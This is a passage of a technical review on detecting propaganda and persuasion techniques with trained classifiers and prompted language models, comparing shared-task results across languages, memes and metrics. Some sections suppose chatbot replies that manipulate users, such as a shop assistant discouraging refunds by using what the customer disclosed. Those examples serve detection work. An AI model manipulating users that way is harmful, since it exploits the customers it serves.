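Accuracy on a technique can be low because the system was trained on too few examples of it, because the technique is vaguely defined, or because recognising it takes information from outside the passage. These causes need different remedies, so a developer should find out which one applies before collecting more data.

The number of examples explains part of the pattern. Across the 14 labels, the rank correlation between training examples and naming scores is 0.66. Without the two most common labels and the rarest, it falls to 0.29. Slogans score 0.59 with 138 examples, while causal oversimplification scores 0.23 with 212. Retraining the system with only 77 examples of loaded language would test the effect directly. If the system still scored well on that label, scarcity alone couldn't explain the bandwagon score.

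A developer can check whether a technique is vaguely defined by looking at how well people agree on it. In the European campaign, annotators disagreed far more about red herring than about loaded language. Jose and colleagues had three people mark six techniques in machine-written articles and compared their counts for each article, using a kappa that gives partial credit for close counts. One person read all 200 articles and the others read 100 each, which gives two values per technique. Kappa was 0.78 and 0.77 for appeal to fear, 0.56 both times for exaggeration, and 0.46 and 0.30 for doubt.

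Low agreement alone does not seem to explain why exaggeration scores so much lower than loaded language, because people agreed even less about doubt, which has almost the same number of training examples as exaggeration and a much higher naming score. Doubt probably scores well despite the low agreement because naming a marked passage is a different task from finding one. Passages that cast doubt are long and often phrased as questions, so they are easy to tell apart from other techniques once someone has marked them. Deciding whether an ordinary question casts doubt at all is harder, and the span finder missed half of the passages that cast doubt. A developer should therefore compare human agreement on whether a technique is present with the detector's score for finding it.

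The system's errors can also help explain why it does poorly on a technique. If it labels exaggerations as loaded language, and annotators mix up the same two labels, the definitions probably overlap. If it gives the most common label to passages that use any of the rare techniques, a lack of training examples is the more likely cause.

The best evidence that missing context lowers scores comes from the repetition technique. Although it has 621 training examples, Li and Xiao's BERT model scored only 0.25 for it on the development set. Their logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, scored 0.67. One of its inputs was whether the passage occurred more than four times in the article, which BERT couldn't detect from the passage alone. Patil and colleagues built a similar classifier without this input, and it scored 0.35, so most of the gain probably came from the input.

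Distinguishing a repeated insult from ordinary name calling requires checking the rest of the article. Li and Xiao built this check into a correction rule. When their system labeled a passage "repetition" but the passage occurred fewer than three times, the rule changed the label based on parts of speech. Two nouns in a row became name calling, and a single adjective or noun became loaded language.

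Straw man also depends on context, because a reader has to know what the opponent originally claimed. It was too rare in the news corpus for anyone to measure how much that context would help. The original claim is easier to find in a chat. If a user asks about cancelling insurance and the assistant replies, "So you don't mind leaving your family unprotected?", the user's real position is in the previous message. A detector that receives only the reply can't compare the two, even if it was trained on many examples of straw man.

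### Reweighting

The most common remedy is to make errors on rare techniques more costly during training. Li and Xiao multiplied the penalty for each error by a weight:

weight = total number of examples / number of examples of the technique

With their counts, the weight is about 83 for the bandwagon label and 2.9 for loaded language, so an error on the bandwagon label is weighted about 29 times as heavily. Patil and colleagues instead used weights in a logistic regression and in a final classifier, which they trained on the outputs of the regression and BERT. The table shows F1 on the development set.

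| Label (development examples) | Li and Xiao, plain BERT | Li and Xiao, weighted BERT | Patil and colleagues, plain BERT | Patil and colleagues, weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority (14) | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Causal oversimplification (18) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Whataboutism group (29) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Thought-terminating cliché (17) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
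| Bandwagon group (5) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| All techniques, micro-F1 | 0.580 | 0.555 | 0.578 | 0.584 |

Li and Xiao conclude that weighting is effective against imbalance. It raised the macro-F1 of their BERT model from 0.36 to 0.40, but the whole gain comes from the five bandwagon examples. Without that label, the average is about 0.38 with or without weighting. The two plain BERT models scored 0.00 and 0.50 on those five examples, so a change of this size can come from ordinary differences in training.

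The evidence from Patil and colleagues is stronger, with macro-F1 rising from 0.383 to 0.436. They credit the linguistic features in their logistic regression, which included word sequences and passage length. But on appeal to authority, the regression alone scored 0.06 and BERT alone 0.00, while the two combined scored 0.40. BERT may have raised the probability of appeal to authority for these passages but still ranked a more common label first, an error the weighted final classifier could correct. Much of the improvement seems to have carried over to the test set, where their system scored 0.31 on appeal to authority and 0.21 on the whataboutism group, though its bandwagon score fell to 0.13.

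A developer can also use different models for different techniques. Li and Xiao used the weighted model for the three rarest labels, the logistic regression for repetition and plain BERT for everything else. They chose the model for each technique using scores on the development set. The hybrid reached a micro-F1 of 0.637 on that set, higher than any of the individual models, but only 0.542 on the test set.

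Jurkiewicz and colleagues found that weighting had almost no effect on a single model, whose micro-F1 was 0.719 without it and 0.718 with it. Weighting may still have helped with rare techniques, because an improvement on those would barely change micro-F1.

### Resampling and generated examples

Oversampling repeats rare examples in the training data, and undersampling removes common ones. Da San Martino and colleagues name SemEval-2020 teams that tried these methods, but their overview doesn't compare scores with and without them. One team, UMSIForeseer, used both and still scored zero on false dilemma, causal oversimplification and the whataboutism group. Without scores for the same system trained on the original data, we can't tell whether resampling helped.

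Generating new examples should add more variety than repeating existing ones. Kranzlein and colleagues made 3,000 near-paraphrases of training passages by randomly replacing words of certain types. They reported a 5% improvement in finding spans, which doesn't show whether rare techniques benefited. Jose and colleagues raised F1 by about 3% by combining undersampling with word substitution, synonyms and back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back), but didn't report the effect of each method separately.

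Paraphrasing also can't supply arguments that the original examples lack. If all 17 bandwagon passages cite opinion polls, their paraphrases will too, and the detector may miss "most of your neighbours have already switched". Labelling new text with an existing model is similarly limited, because a span finder that missed four of five bandwagon passages will collect few new ones. In the winner's tests, this self-training slightly lowered a single model's naming score, from 0.719 to 0.714.

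### Separate classifiers and merged labels

Jose and colleagues trained six separate classifiers, each of which decides whether a sentence contains a particular technique. They report that this worked significantly better than one model for all six, though they don't say by how much. With separate classifiers, the system doesn't have to choose only one technique per sentence, and the developer can balance the training data for each technique. But a list of 23 techniques would need 23 models, and the one for bandwagon would still have only 17 real examples to learn from.

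Merging labels gives a classifier more examples per label, but those examples are less alike. The winning system at SemEval-2020 got its lowest and third-lowest scores on the two merged labels. The organisers didn't test systems on the unmerged labels, so merging may still have helped.

### From 0.30 to 0.82

The largest reported improvement comes from Jose and colleagues, who in 2026 trained on the 2019 corpus. Their preliminary detector, which marked exact phrases, had an F1 of 0.30. When they changed the task to deciding whether a whole sentence contained a technique, F1 rose to 0.82. The final detector covers only the six most frequent techniques other than repetition.

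Much of this increase could come from an easier task. A sentence classifier doesn't have to find where a phrase starts and ends, and the final detector uses a shorter list of techniques that leaves out straw man. Jose and colleagues don't say how many techniques the 0.30 figure covered, so the effect of the shorter list is unknown.

The test data may also have changed. Jose and colleagues used undersampling but don't say whether they applied it to the test data as well as the training data. The six techniques have 5,671 instances in 21,230 sentences, so on average each occurs in less than 5% of sentences. A classifier that catches 80% of the sentences with a technique and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have precision, recall and F1 of 0.80 on a test set with 100 sentences of each kind. On 1,000 sentences of which 50 contain the technique, it would make 40 correct flags and 190 false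 ones, and its F1 would fall to 0.29. Rebalancing the test set could therefore produce a gap as large as the reported one without any improvement in the classifier.

The scores are another reason for caution. For name calling, Jose and colleagues report a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.84. The F1 of a single class can't be lower than both its precision and its recall, so these figures must be averages, probably over sentences with and without the technique. If so, correctly classifying sentences without the technique would count towards the 0.82, whereas SemEval's span score gives no credit for text that a system correctly leaves unmarked.

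They also write that their detector can reliably catch 68% of all annotated instances in the corpus. The five techniques they kept after dropping doubt make up the same share (5,109 of 7,485), so the figure seems to describe how much of the corpus their list covers. The detector would miss some of those 5,109 instances.

### Rare tactics in chatbot replies

A chatbot tactic that does serious harm may be as rare in training data as bandwagon appeals are in news. Suppose 1 in 500 replies from a shop's chatbot discourages a refund by using something the customer disclosed. Annotators would have to read about 50,000 replies to find 100 examples. If the developer labels only 2,000 replies, the set will contain about four examples, and the overall score will mostly reflect how well the detector recognises more common features, such as enthusiastic adjectives.

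The developer should therefore decide which tactics matter and collect test examples of those first. With five examples, each one changes recall by 20 percentage points. Estimating recall to within 10 points, at 95% confidence, takes about 100 examples. Replies written specifically for the test set can help reach that number, but the developer should report their scores separately from those on real conversations. For a tactic with only a few real examples, it's more honest to report how many the detector caught than to give an F1 score.

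## Detection in other languages and in memes

A company that wants to check its assistant's replies in ten languages can label texts in all ten, or label texts in only a few, train a detector on those, and hope it works on the rest. The second option is possible because some transformers, such as XLM-RoBERTa, are trained on ordinary text in many languages and represent sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers, whatever the language. A model trained to recognise appeals to fear in Italian may then recognise some in Greek without any labelled Greek examples.

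### Six languages in training, nine in the test

In SemEval-2023 Task 3, teams received labelled news articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, and the test added Georgian, Greek and Spanish. For each paragraph, a system had to list which of the 23 techniques in the European list it contained, but did not have to mark where they appeared.

We expect a system to do worse on the three new languages, but comparing its scores across languages doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the language, because the articles differ too. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2024) reused this corpus, and its counts work out at about 8 labelled spans per article in Georgian, 11 in Greek and 18 in Spanish, compared with 39 in the Italian development articles. Precision, and with it F1, tends to fall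 where techniques are rarer. The Georgian articles also contain only 218 spans, fewer than ten per technique on average, which is too few to show which techniques a system can still detect in Georgian.

A better test would compare two detectors on the same Italian articles. A developer could include Italian examples in one detector's training data and replace them in the other's with the same number of examples from other languages. The difference in scores would show how much the Italian training examples helped.

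### Finding spans in new languages

The same paper by Piskorski and colleagues describes a harder competition, held as part of CheckThat!, a yearly set of tasks related to fact-checking. Systems had to find each span and name its technique, which combined two steps that SemEval-2020 had kept separate. The test articles were new and came in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene, but only English had training data. Of the 23 teams that registered, two submitted results, and the organisers later added their own system.

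The scoring was lenient about boundaries. A flag with the wrong technique earned nothing, but one with the right technique earned credit as follows:

- full credit if it covered at least half of the gold span and was at most twice as long
- shared characters / length of the gold span, if it covered less than half and was at most twice as long
- shared characters / length of the flag, if it was between two and four times as long as the gold span
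- nothing if it was longer than that

Suppose the gold span is "begging for bread" (17 characters). A system that marks "this town begging for bread" (27 characters) gets full credit. One that marks "will leave every family in this town begging for bread" (54 characters) gets 17/54, or 0.31.

The published pseudocode for this measure can undercount misses, so anyone who reuses the measure should check that step. The pseudocode pairs flags with gold spans until one list is empty, even when a pair has nothing in common, and counts only unpaired gold spans as missed. If an article had 100 gold spans and a system made 100 flags, 10 of them exactly right, the pseudocode would count no misses and give an F1 of 0.18 instead of 0.10. The organisers' software may handle this correctly, but a new version written from the paper would not.

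| Test language | Gold spans | Best team: micro-F1 | Best team: macro-F1 | Organisers' system: micro-F1 | Organisers' system: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,599 | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Bulgarian | 1,732 | 0.114 | 0.081 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Portuguese | 1,727 | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.120 |
| Slovene | 4,591 | 0.123 | 0.075 | 0.153 | 0.127 |
| Arabic | 2,197 | 0.301 | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.059 |

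Weak systems don't explain these very low scores, because the organisers' system would have ranked between about first and third on the SemEval-2023 test in each of the six training languages. Piskorski and colleagues conclude that spans are harder to work with than paragraphs. That is probably right, but the articles and some of the languages were also new, and the training data contained nothing on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, one of the main topics in the test. Slightly wrong span boundaries can't be the main problem, because the measure allows for them.

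Surprisingly, the organisers' system did worse on English, the only test language with its own training data, than on Bulgarian, Portuguese or Slovene. A shortage of labelled English examples can't explain that result.

One possible cause is the English test labels. Before a curator settled them, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.168 for English, the lowest of the four languages with a reported figure. Portuguese had the highest, 0.587. Another possible cause is the English training labels. The training set has 536 English articles, the same number as the SemEval-2020 corpus. If they are the same articles with their old labels, no passages in them are labeled with techniques that the European list added later, such as questioning the reputation and appeal to values. These two techniques make up about 19% of the English test labels. The system could still learn them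 from the other languages, but the English examples would have taught it to leave such passages unmarked.

The articles also came from 80 different outlets in English and only 9 in Bulgarian, so the English test was more varied.

### Translating the training data

The team UniBO made up for the missing languages by machine-translating training articles into them. To transfer the annotators' labels, it used a second model that matched words in the translation to words in the original. If annotators had marked "disgraceful" in "disgraceful budget", the Portuguese version would be "orçamento vergonhoso", where the adjective comes second. Copying the label's position would mark the word for "budget". The second model links "disgraceful" to "vergonhoso", so the label can be moved there.

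UniBO then trained one classifier to pick out sentences that contained at least one technique and 23 more, one per technique, to mark the words that used it. Its system had a higher micro-F1 than the organisers' system on English and Arabic, but a lower one on the other three languages. The organisers' system relied on XLM-RoBERTa's multilingual pretraining. The two systems also differed in many other ways, so comparing their scores doesn't establish whether translation helps.

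Translating training data can remove a persuasion technique but keep its label. A slogan can lose its rhyme, and a loaded word may become neutral. The detector is then trained to treat the neutral word as loaded. A developer who translates training data should have a native speaker check a sample of the projected labels before using them.

### Arabic news and tweets

Arabic has its own series of competitions. At WANLP 2022, teams tried to detect 20 propaganda techniques in Arabic tweets. ArAIEval followed in 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 edition covered the same propaganda techniques as CheckThat! in several kinds of Arabic text.

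Mela, the CheckThat! winner on Arabic, scored a micro-F1 of 0.301, about twice the best score in any other language. The team used a version of BERT trained on both English and Arabic text. But 60.9% of the Arabic labels were loaded language, compared with 15% to 26% in the other languages, so a system could do well in micro-F1 by finding emotional words and little else. Averaged over all techniques, Mela scored 0.080 and UniBO 0.068, so most of Mela's lead came from the common labels.

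Arabic writers may use more loaded language than others, but differences in annotation could also explain the figures. In the other four languages, two people labelled each whole article and a curator reconciled their work. The Arabic team labelled paragraphs, many of them from different articles. Three annotators marked each paragraph, and two curators then settled the labels. ArPro, a larger corpus of Arabic news paragraphs, was labelled in the same two steps.

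The three distraction techniques make up 0.3% of the Arabic labels and 4.0% of the Bulgarian ones. The Arabic annotators may have missed some distractions because they labeled single paragraphs, and recognizing a distraction depends on seeing the wider argument. Having them label some complete articles would show whether the difference comes from the language or the procedure.

Annotation teams can also interpret the same definition differently. Piskorski and colleagues checked for this with the embedding-based method from the 2023 campaign, and found teams that disagreed about what a label meant or how long a span should be. They corrected the inconsistencies they found, but their consistency measure, excluding Arabic, rose only from 0.608 to 0.611 with all techniques included, and from 0.279 to 0.284 without loaded language and name calling. A detector that had learned the Italian team's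 labeling habits would therefore score lower in Slovene even if it handled Slovene perfectly.

### Parliaments and Telegram in Slavic languages

BSNLP's 2025 shared task, *Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, moved from news to parliamentary debates and social media, in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish, Russian and Slovene. Systems had to detect and classify the techniques in each paragraph, from a list of 25. Teams could train on the existing SemEval and CLEF data, which included three Slavic languages.

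*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a public corpus made from part of the data for this task, with labels for spans and sentences. The corpus has 222 documents and 7,412 labelled spans. The Bulgarian and Polish documents are parliamentary transcripts averaging well over 1,000 words. The Russian ones are Telegram posts averaging 359 words, and more than half of them are about the war in Ukraine.

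In the first experiment, a classifier identified the technique used in each labelled span from the span alone, without the surrounding text. The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple method that finds the boundary that best separates two classes, and its only input was sequences of three to five characters. The table gives F1 scores, with the number of spans in brackets.

| Technique | Bulgarian debates | Polish debates | Russian Telegram |
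|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 0.56 (343) | 0.37 (90) | 0.09 (76) |
| Loaded language | 0.60 (363) | 0.68 (461) | 0.32 (222) |
| Repetition | 0.59 (123) | 0.59 (298) | 0.00 (4) |
| Appeal to values | 0.03 (56) | 0.41 (236) | 0.15 (49) |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.05 (95) | 0.00 (33) | 0.07 (120) |
| All 25, micro-F1 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| All 25, macro-F1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Piskorski and colleagues attribute the weak Russian results to the smaller amount of data. This is plainly right for some techniques, such as repetition, where four examples are too few to train a classifier. It also fits appeal to values, where Polish has more than four times as many examples as Bulgarian and a far better score. But it doesn't fit causal oversimplification, which has more examples in Russian than in Polish or Bulgarian and scores close to zero in all three. Recognizing that technique requires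 knowing whether an event had other causes, which you can't tell from sequences of characters.

Data size doesn't fully explain the gap in name calling either. Polish has only 14 more examples than Russian, but its score is four times as high. Genre may explain some of the difference, because politicians in a debate tend to use the same few insults, while people on Telegram may be more inventive.

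The way the researchers tested the classifier may have widened the gap. The score of 0.59 for repetition is suspicious, because nobody can tell from a phrase by itself that a speaker has said it before. The researchers trained the classifier on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. If they split speeches between the training and test data, one copy of a repeated phrase could be in each. The classifier could then score well by recognising a phrase it had already seen labelled "repetition". Repeated insults would raise the score for name calling in the same way. Short Telegram posts contain fewer repeated phrases, so the Russian score would rise less.

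In a second experiment, Piskorski and colleagues trained transformers to name the techniques in whole sentences, and the gap between languages changed. F1 for name calling was 0.68 in Bulgarian and 0.27 in both Polish and Russian. The test sets had only 11 Polish and 22 Russian sentences with name calling, so the tie is also weak evidence. Each language also had a different transformer. The Russian one was trained on about half as many sentences as the others and scored zero on 19 of the 25 techniques.

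Prompted models, which weren't trained on this corpus, also did worse on Russian. Their best micro-F1 for the six broad groups of techniques was 0.28, compared with 0.40 for Bulgarian and 0.36 for Polish. The amount of training data can't explain that difference. The experiments suggest that data size matters a great deal for the trained classifiers, but that something else also makes the Russian posts harder. They can't show whether it is the language, because all the Russian texts come from Telegram and none of the others do.

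Two further experiments would help to separate the causes. The first is to cut the Bulgarian and Polish training sets down to the size of the Russian one and see how far the scores for those two languages fall. The second is to label Russian parliamentary debates or Bulgarian Telegram posts, so that at least one language appears in both genres. Another team has already labelled about 9,500 posts in Russian and Ukrainian from Ukrainian Telegram channels, using a shorter list of techniques. Training on the Russian posts would show how much additional data helps when the genre stays the same.

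Topic can mislead a detector here, just as an outlet's style can in news. Appeals to values are more frequent in documents about abortion, which comes up in 14 of the 53 Polish documents and none of the Bulgarian ones. The Polish transformer's F1 of 0.61 for appeals to values may partly reflect vocabulary from that debate. A developer can check this by training the detector without the abortion documents and testing it only on them.

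### Which scores are comparable

The table puts these results next to the best scores from SemEval-2020.

| Data | What the system does | Labels | Metric | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2020, English news | Finds spans without naming them | 1 | F1 with credit for overlap | 0.517 |
| SemEval-2020, English news | Names marked spans | 14 | Micro-F1 | 0.637 |
| CheckThat! 2024, English news | Finds and names spans | 23 | Micro-F1 with credit for overlap | 0.092 |
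| CheckThat! 2024, Bulgarian, Portuguese and Slovene news | Finds and names spans | 23 | Micro-F1 with credit for overlap | 0.132 to 0.153 |
| CheckThat! 2024, Arabic news | Finds and names spans | 23 | Micro-F1 with credit for overlap | 0.301 |
| Slavic corpus, Bulgarian and Polish debates | Names marked spans | 25 | Micro-F1 | 0.34 and 0.35 |
| Slavic corpus, Russian Telegram | Names marked spans | 25 | Micro-F1 | 0.11 |
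| Slavic corpus, all three languages | Names techniques in a sentence | 25 | Macro-F1 | 0.24, 0.23 and 0.07 |

The English score of 0.637 and the Bulgarian score of 0.34 come from different systems and tasks, so they don't show that naming techniques is harder in Bulgarian. The English systems were large transformers that chose among 14 labels and could read the surrounding article, while the Bulgarian classifier counted characters, chose among 25 labels and saw only the span. The last row isn't comparable with the others because it is the only one in macro-F1.

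Hitachi's system would have scored roughly 0.33 on English news at SemEval-2020 if it had both found and named techniques. The best score on English news at CheckThat! was less than a third of that. Part of the drop must come from CheckThat!'s longer list of techniques, new outlets and topics, and different annotators. Even so, the drop is a reason not to expect a published score to hold on next year's news, let alone on a chatbot's replies.

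### Techniques in memes

A meme combines an image with a short text that can be harmless by itself. Suppose the caption "Thank you for our new health plan" appears over a photograph of a cemetery. The words are polite, but the meme attacks whoever made the plan and appeals to the fear of death.

SemEval-2021 Task 6 and SemEval-2024 Task 4 both dealt with memes and used the list of 22 techniques, two of which occur only in the image. In both competitions, systems had to identify the techniques in a meme's text and, separately, those in the whole meme. Piskorski and colleagues note that the 2024 task also included languages other than English, such as Bulgarian and Macedonian.

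### Part credit for the right family

The 2024 competition also scored techniques hierarchically, giving a wrong answer some credit if it came from the right family. Ordinary F1 treats all wrong labels alike. If the correct label for a meme is whataboutism, the answers "red herring" and "slogans" both score zero, even though a red herring, like whataboutism, distracts from the argument.

Hierarchical F1 adds each label's family to both the gold labels and the system's answer, and then calculates precision and recall as usual. With the six groups of the European list as families, the example works out as follows:

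| System's answer | Answer with family | Shared with {whataboutism, distraction} | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whataboutism | {whataboutism, distraction} | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red herring | {red herring, distraction} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slogans | {slogans, call} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Distraction" only | {distraction} | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last row shows that where the rules accept a family name as an answer, an unsure system does better by naming only the family than by guessing the wrong technique. This would suit a chat window, since "this reply changes the subject" is more useful to a reader than the wrong name for how it does so.

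Hierarchical scores are higher than ordinary ones for the same answers. Suppose a system labels 100 memes with one technique each, names the right technique in 40 and gets only the family right in another 30. Its ordinary F1 is 0.40 and its hierarchical F1 is 0.55. The gap also depends on the number of levels in the hierarchy. If a further level grouped distraction and simplification under "faulty reasoning", the red herring in the example would share two of three labels with the gold answer, and its score would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 for the same answer. Hierarchical scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same hierarchy.

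### What the image adds

Dimitrov and colleagues concluded from their 2021 meme corpus that a detector has to interpret the text and the image together. Subtracting the score for a meme's text from the score for the whole meme does not measure the image's contribution, because the two scores are based on different gold labels. Suppose annotators find 100 techniques in a set of memes, and 85 of them are recognisable from the text. A perfect text detector would score 1.00 on the first task, but on the second it would have a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92. The score drops by 0.08 because the second task contains more techniques, so the drop doesn't measure how well a system uses images.

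The right way to measure what the image adds is to test the same model with and without it, scoring both runs against the labels for the whole meme. A higher score with the image doesn't prove that the model can detect how the picture changes the meaning of the words, because it may have learned only that photographs of a certain politician usually come with smears. A developer can test for this by replacing the photograph in each meme with a different one of the same person. If the model still flags a meme whose only attack depended on the original scene, it is relying on the face.

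The screen around an assistant's reply can add persuasion that isn't in the text, as the image in a meme does. A shopping assistant might write "This one would suit you well" above a product card with a crossed-out price and a countdown clock. The sentence is an ordinary recommendation, and the pressure comes from the clock. A detector that receives only the text will miss that pressure, however much text it was trained on, so the developer has to record what the user saw as well as what the assistant wrote.

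The two meme tasks also suggest a way to find out how much a text-only detector would miss. One group of annotators labels a few hundred replies from the text alone, and another labels the same replies with the full screen and the earlier conversation. If only the second group marks a technique, the text alone may not be enough to detect it. Techniques that only the first group marks may be false alarms. For example, a warning that an offer ends today can look like pressure to an annotator who doesn't know that the user asked about the deadline. Since two groups would disagree somewhat even with the same material, a third group should also label the replies from the text alone. Comparing its labels with the first group's would show how much disagreement to expect when the material is the same.

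## Prompted language models compared with trained classifiers

A developer who has labelled examples can still usually get a more accurate detector by training a model on them than by describing the techniques to a general model in a prompt. But the gap is smaller than some published comparisons suggest, and one recent test showed no gap in identifying which techniques occur anywhere in an article. Prompting takes little enough work to try first, as long as the developer has a labelled test set to score it on.

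### What the prompt contains

A typical prompt contains a list of techniques with definitions, the text to examine and instructions for formatting the answer. Sahitaj and colleagues used a model to make suggestions to annotators, and in their prompt they also defined what counted as propaganda in their setting. For each tweet, the model had to return the exact words of every span, an explanation and the technique, as well as one technique for the whole tweet. It returned these in JSON, a format that programs can read.

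A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a few. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) used a search model to find labelled examples similar to the text being analysed. Adding these examples to the prompt improved results on every Arabic task, but this method requires labelled data.

A long list of techniques can also be split across two prompts. In *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025), the model first picks a broad category and then chooses among the techniques in that category. The second list is shorter, but it leaves out the right technique if the model picked the wrong category.

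### Why spans are harder than labels

The span finders at SemEval-2020 tagged the words of the article, so their output always lined up with the text. A prompted model writes its answer as new text, so a program has to match it to the original. Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam (2024), in *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, found that GPT-4 could name a technique and quote the right words but give start and end positions that didn't fit them. They ignored the positions and used the first place where the quoted words appeared, which marks the wrong span if only a later use is persuasive.

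Kmainasi and colleagues tested two formats that don't require the model to count characters. In one, the model repeats the whole text and puts tags around each span, which makes the output long, and the model may change the wording as it copies. In the other, it lists each technique with the quoted words and an occurrence number, so "disgraceful, 2" means the second time that word appears. The list can also include overlapping spans.

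### GPT-4 against earlier trained models

Hasanain and colleagues used 1,326 Arabic news paragraphs from ArPro to compare GPT-4 with two trained transformers. Each table cell gives micro-F1, then macro-F1.

| Task | AraBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda or not | 0.767 / 0.750 | 0.627 / 0.386 | 0.526 / 0.510 | 0.592 / 0.590 |
| Six groups of techniques | 0.656 / 0.321 | 0.595 / 0.244 | 0.540 / 0.341 | 0.587 / 0.385 |
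| 23 techniques | 0.543 / 0.086 | 0.608 / 0.128 | 0.372 / 0.156 | 0.467 / 0.212 |

"Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?" concludes that trained models consistently outperform GPT-4. At least one trained model always beat it on micro-F1, which gives common techniques more weight. But GPT-4 scored higher on macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, for both the six groups and the 23 techniques, even without examples in the prompt. Loaded language makes up half of the labels in ArPro, the paper's dataset, while the training data contain only 19 cases of straw man, so the trained models had little chance to learn the rare techniques. A developer could use a trained classifier for common techniques and a prompted model for rare ones, although GPT-4's macro-F1 of 0.212 is still poor.

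Training can also fail to produce a useful classifier. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.627 on the first task, which equals the share of paragraphs that contain propaganda, so it probably flagged every paragraph.

When GPT-4 was asked to find spans and name the technique in each, its micro-F1 was between 0.057 and 0.138 across seven languages. Random spans scored 0.017 at most. Hasanain and colleagues didn't score a trained model on this task. The best trained team at CheckThat! 2024 reached 0.092 in English, on different articles, so these results don't show that GPT-4 was worse than trained models at finding spans.

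Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, reported a much larger gap. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six common techniques from the 2019 corpus. GPT-4 had the best macro-F1 of the three, 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the winning system from SemEval-2020.

The 0.67 almost certainly comes from the easier task of naming the techniques in passages that annotators had already marked. The best 2019 system that had to find the passages and name the techniques scored 0.249. Jose and Greenstadt's other comparison is fairer, because it uses a 2019 neural network that had to find the phrases itself. That network scored 0.14 on the same six techniques, about the same as GPT-4. The comparison still slightly favours GPT-4, whose score comes from the best of several prompts.

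Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023), in *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*, had already found GPT-4 comparable to a trained RoBERTa model. They used the SemEval-2020 articles but tested only whether the models could identify which of the 14 techniques were present, not where they occurred. This difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers.

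### Tests with newer models

Three papers from 2026 tested newer models. Kmainasi and colleagues asked whether a short text contained any technique. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) asked which of 14 techniques occurred in a whole article. Piskorski and colleagues asked which of the six broad groups occurred in a sentence from their Slavic corpus.

| Test | Text | Labels | Metric | Best prompted model | Best trained model |
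|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kmainasi and colleagues, English | News sentences | 1 | Macro-F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, 0.683 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, 0.735 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, Arabic | News and social media posts | 1 | Macro-F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.672 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, 0.763 |
| Creanga and colleagues, English | News articles | 14 | Micro-F1 | Gemini Flash 2.5, 0.636 | DeBERTa, 0.632 |
| Piskorski and colleagues, Bulgarian | Sentences from debates | 6 | Micro-F1 | Gemma 3 27B, 0.40 | None tested |

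Larger and newer models didn't do better in the tests by Kmainasi and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 0.657 in English and 0.646 in Arabic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.673 and 0.505. Each of the small open models tested beat both, but in only one language. Llama scored highest in Arabic but 0.437 in English, where always giving the more common label would have scored 0.419. A developer would have needed labelled texts in both languages to find this out.

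The scores that Creanga and colleagues report as macro-F1 must be micro-F1, because Gemini's 0.636 is exactly the harmonic mean of its overall precision and recall, while its scores on the 14 techniques average 0.52. Their results also aren't comparable with those from SemEval-2020's naming task, on which they claim a new record, because systems in that task received the marked passages.

Naming the techniques in a whole article is easier in some ways, because a system needs to recognise only one instance of a technique to get full credit for it. Several models scored 0.94 or 0.95 on loaded language. If nine articles in ten contain it, a system that always answered "loaded language" would do equally well. The trained classifier may also be too weak for a fair comparison, since Creanga and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of DeBERTa and a small classifier on top of it.

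Piskorski and colleagues tested five models with two kinds of prompt. One asked a separate yes-or-no question about each group of techniques, and the other asked for all the groups present in the sentence. Averaged over models, languages and groups, F1 was about 0.27 with separate questions and 0.25 with the single question, a small gain that required six times as many questions. Scores for attacks on reputation and manipulative wording were mostly above 0.40, while those for distraction never exceeded 0.28. In Russian, no model scored above the roughly 0.14 that flagging every sentence as distraction would have achieved.

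### Over-flagging

One explanation for the gap is that prompted models flag too much. Recall divided by precision gives the number of flags a system makes per gold label, because both have the number of correct flags as their numerator. The table shows this ratio for results from Creanga and colleagues, who used one prompt that asked only for techniques and another that also asked for explanations.

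| Model | Prompt asks for | Precision | Recall | Flags per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | Techniques | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Techniques | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Techniques and explanations | 0.37 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Techniques | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Techniques | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

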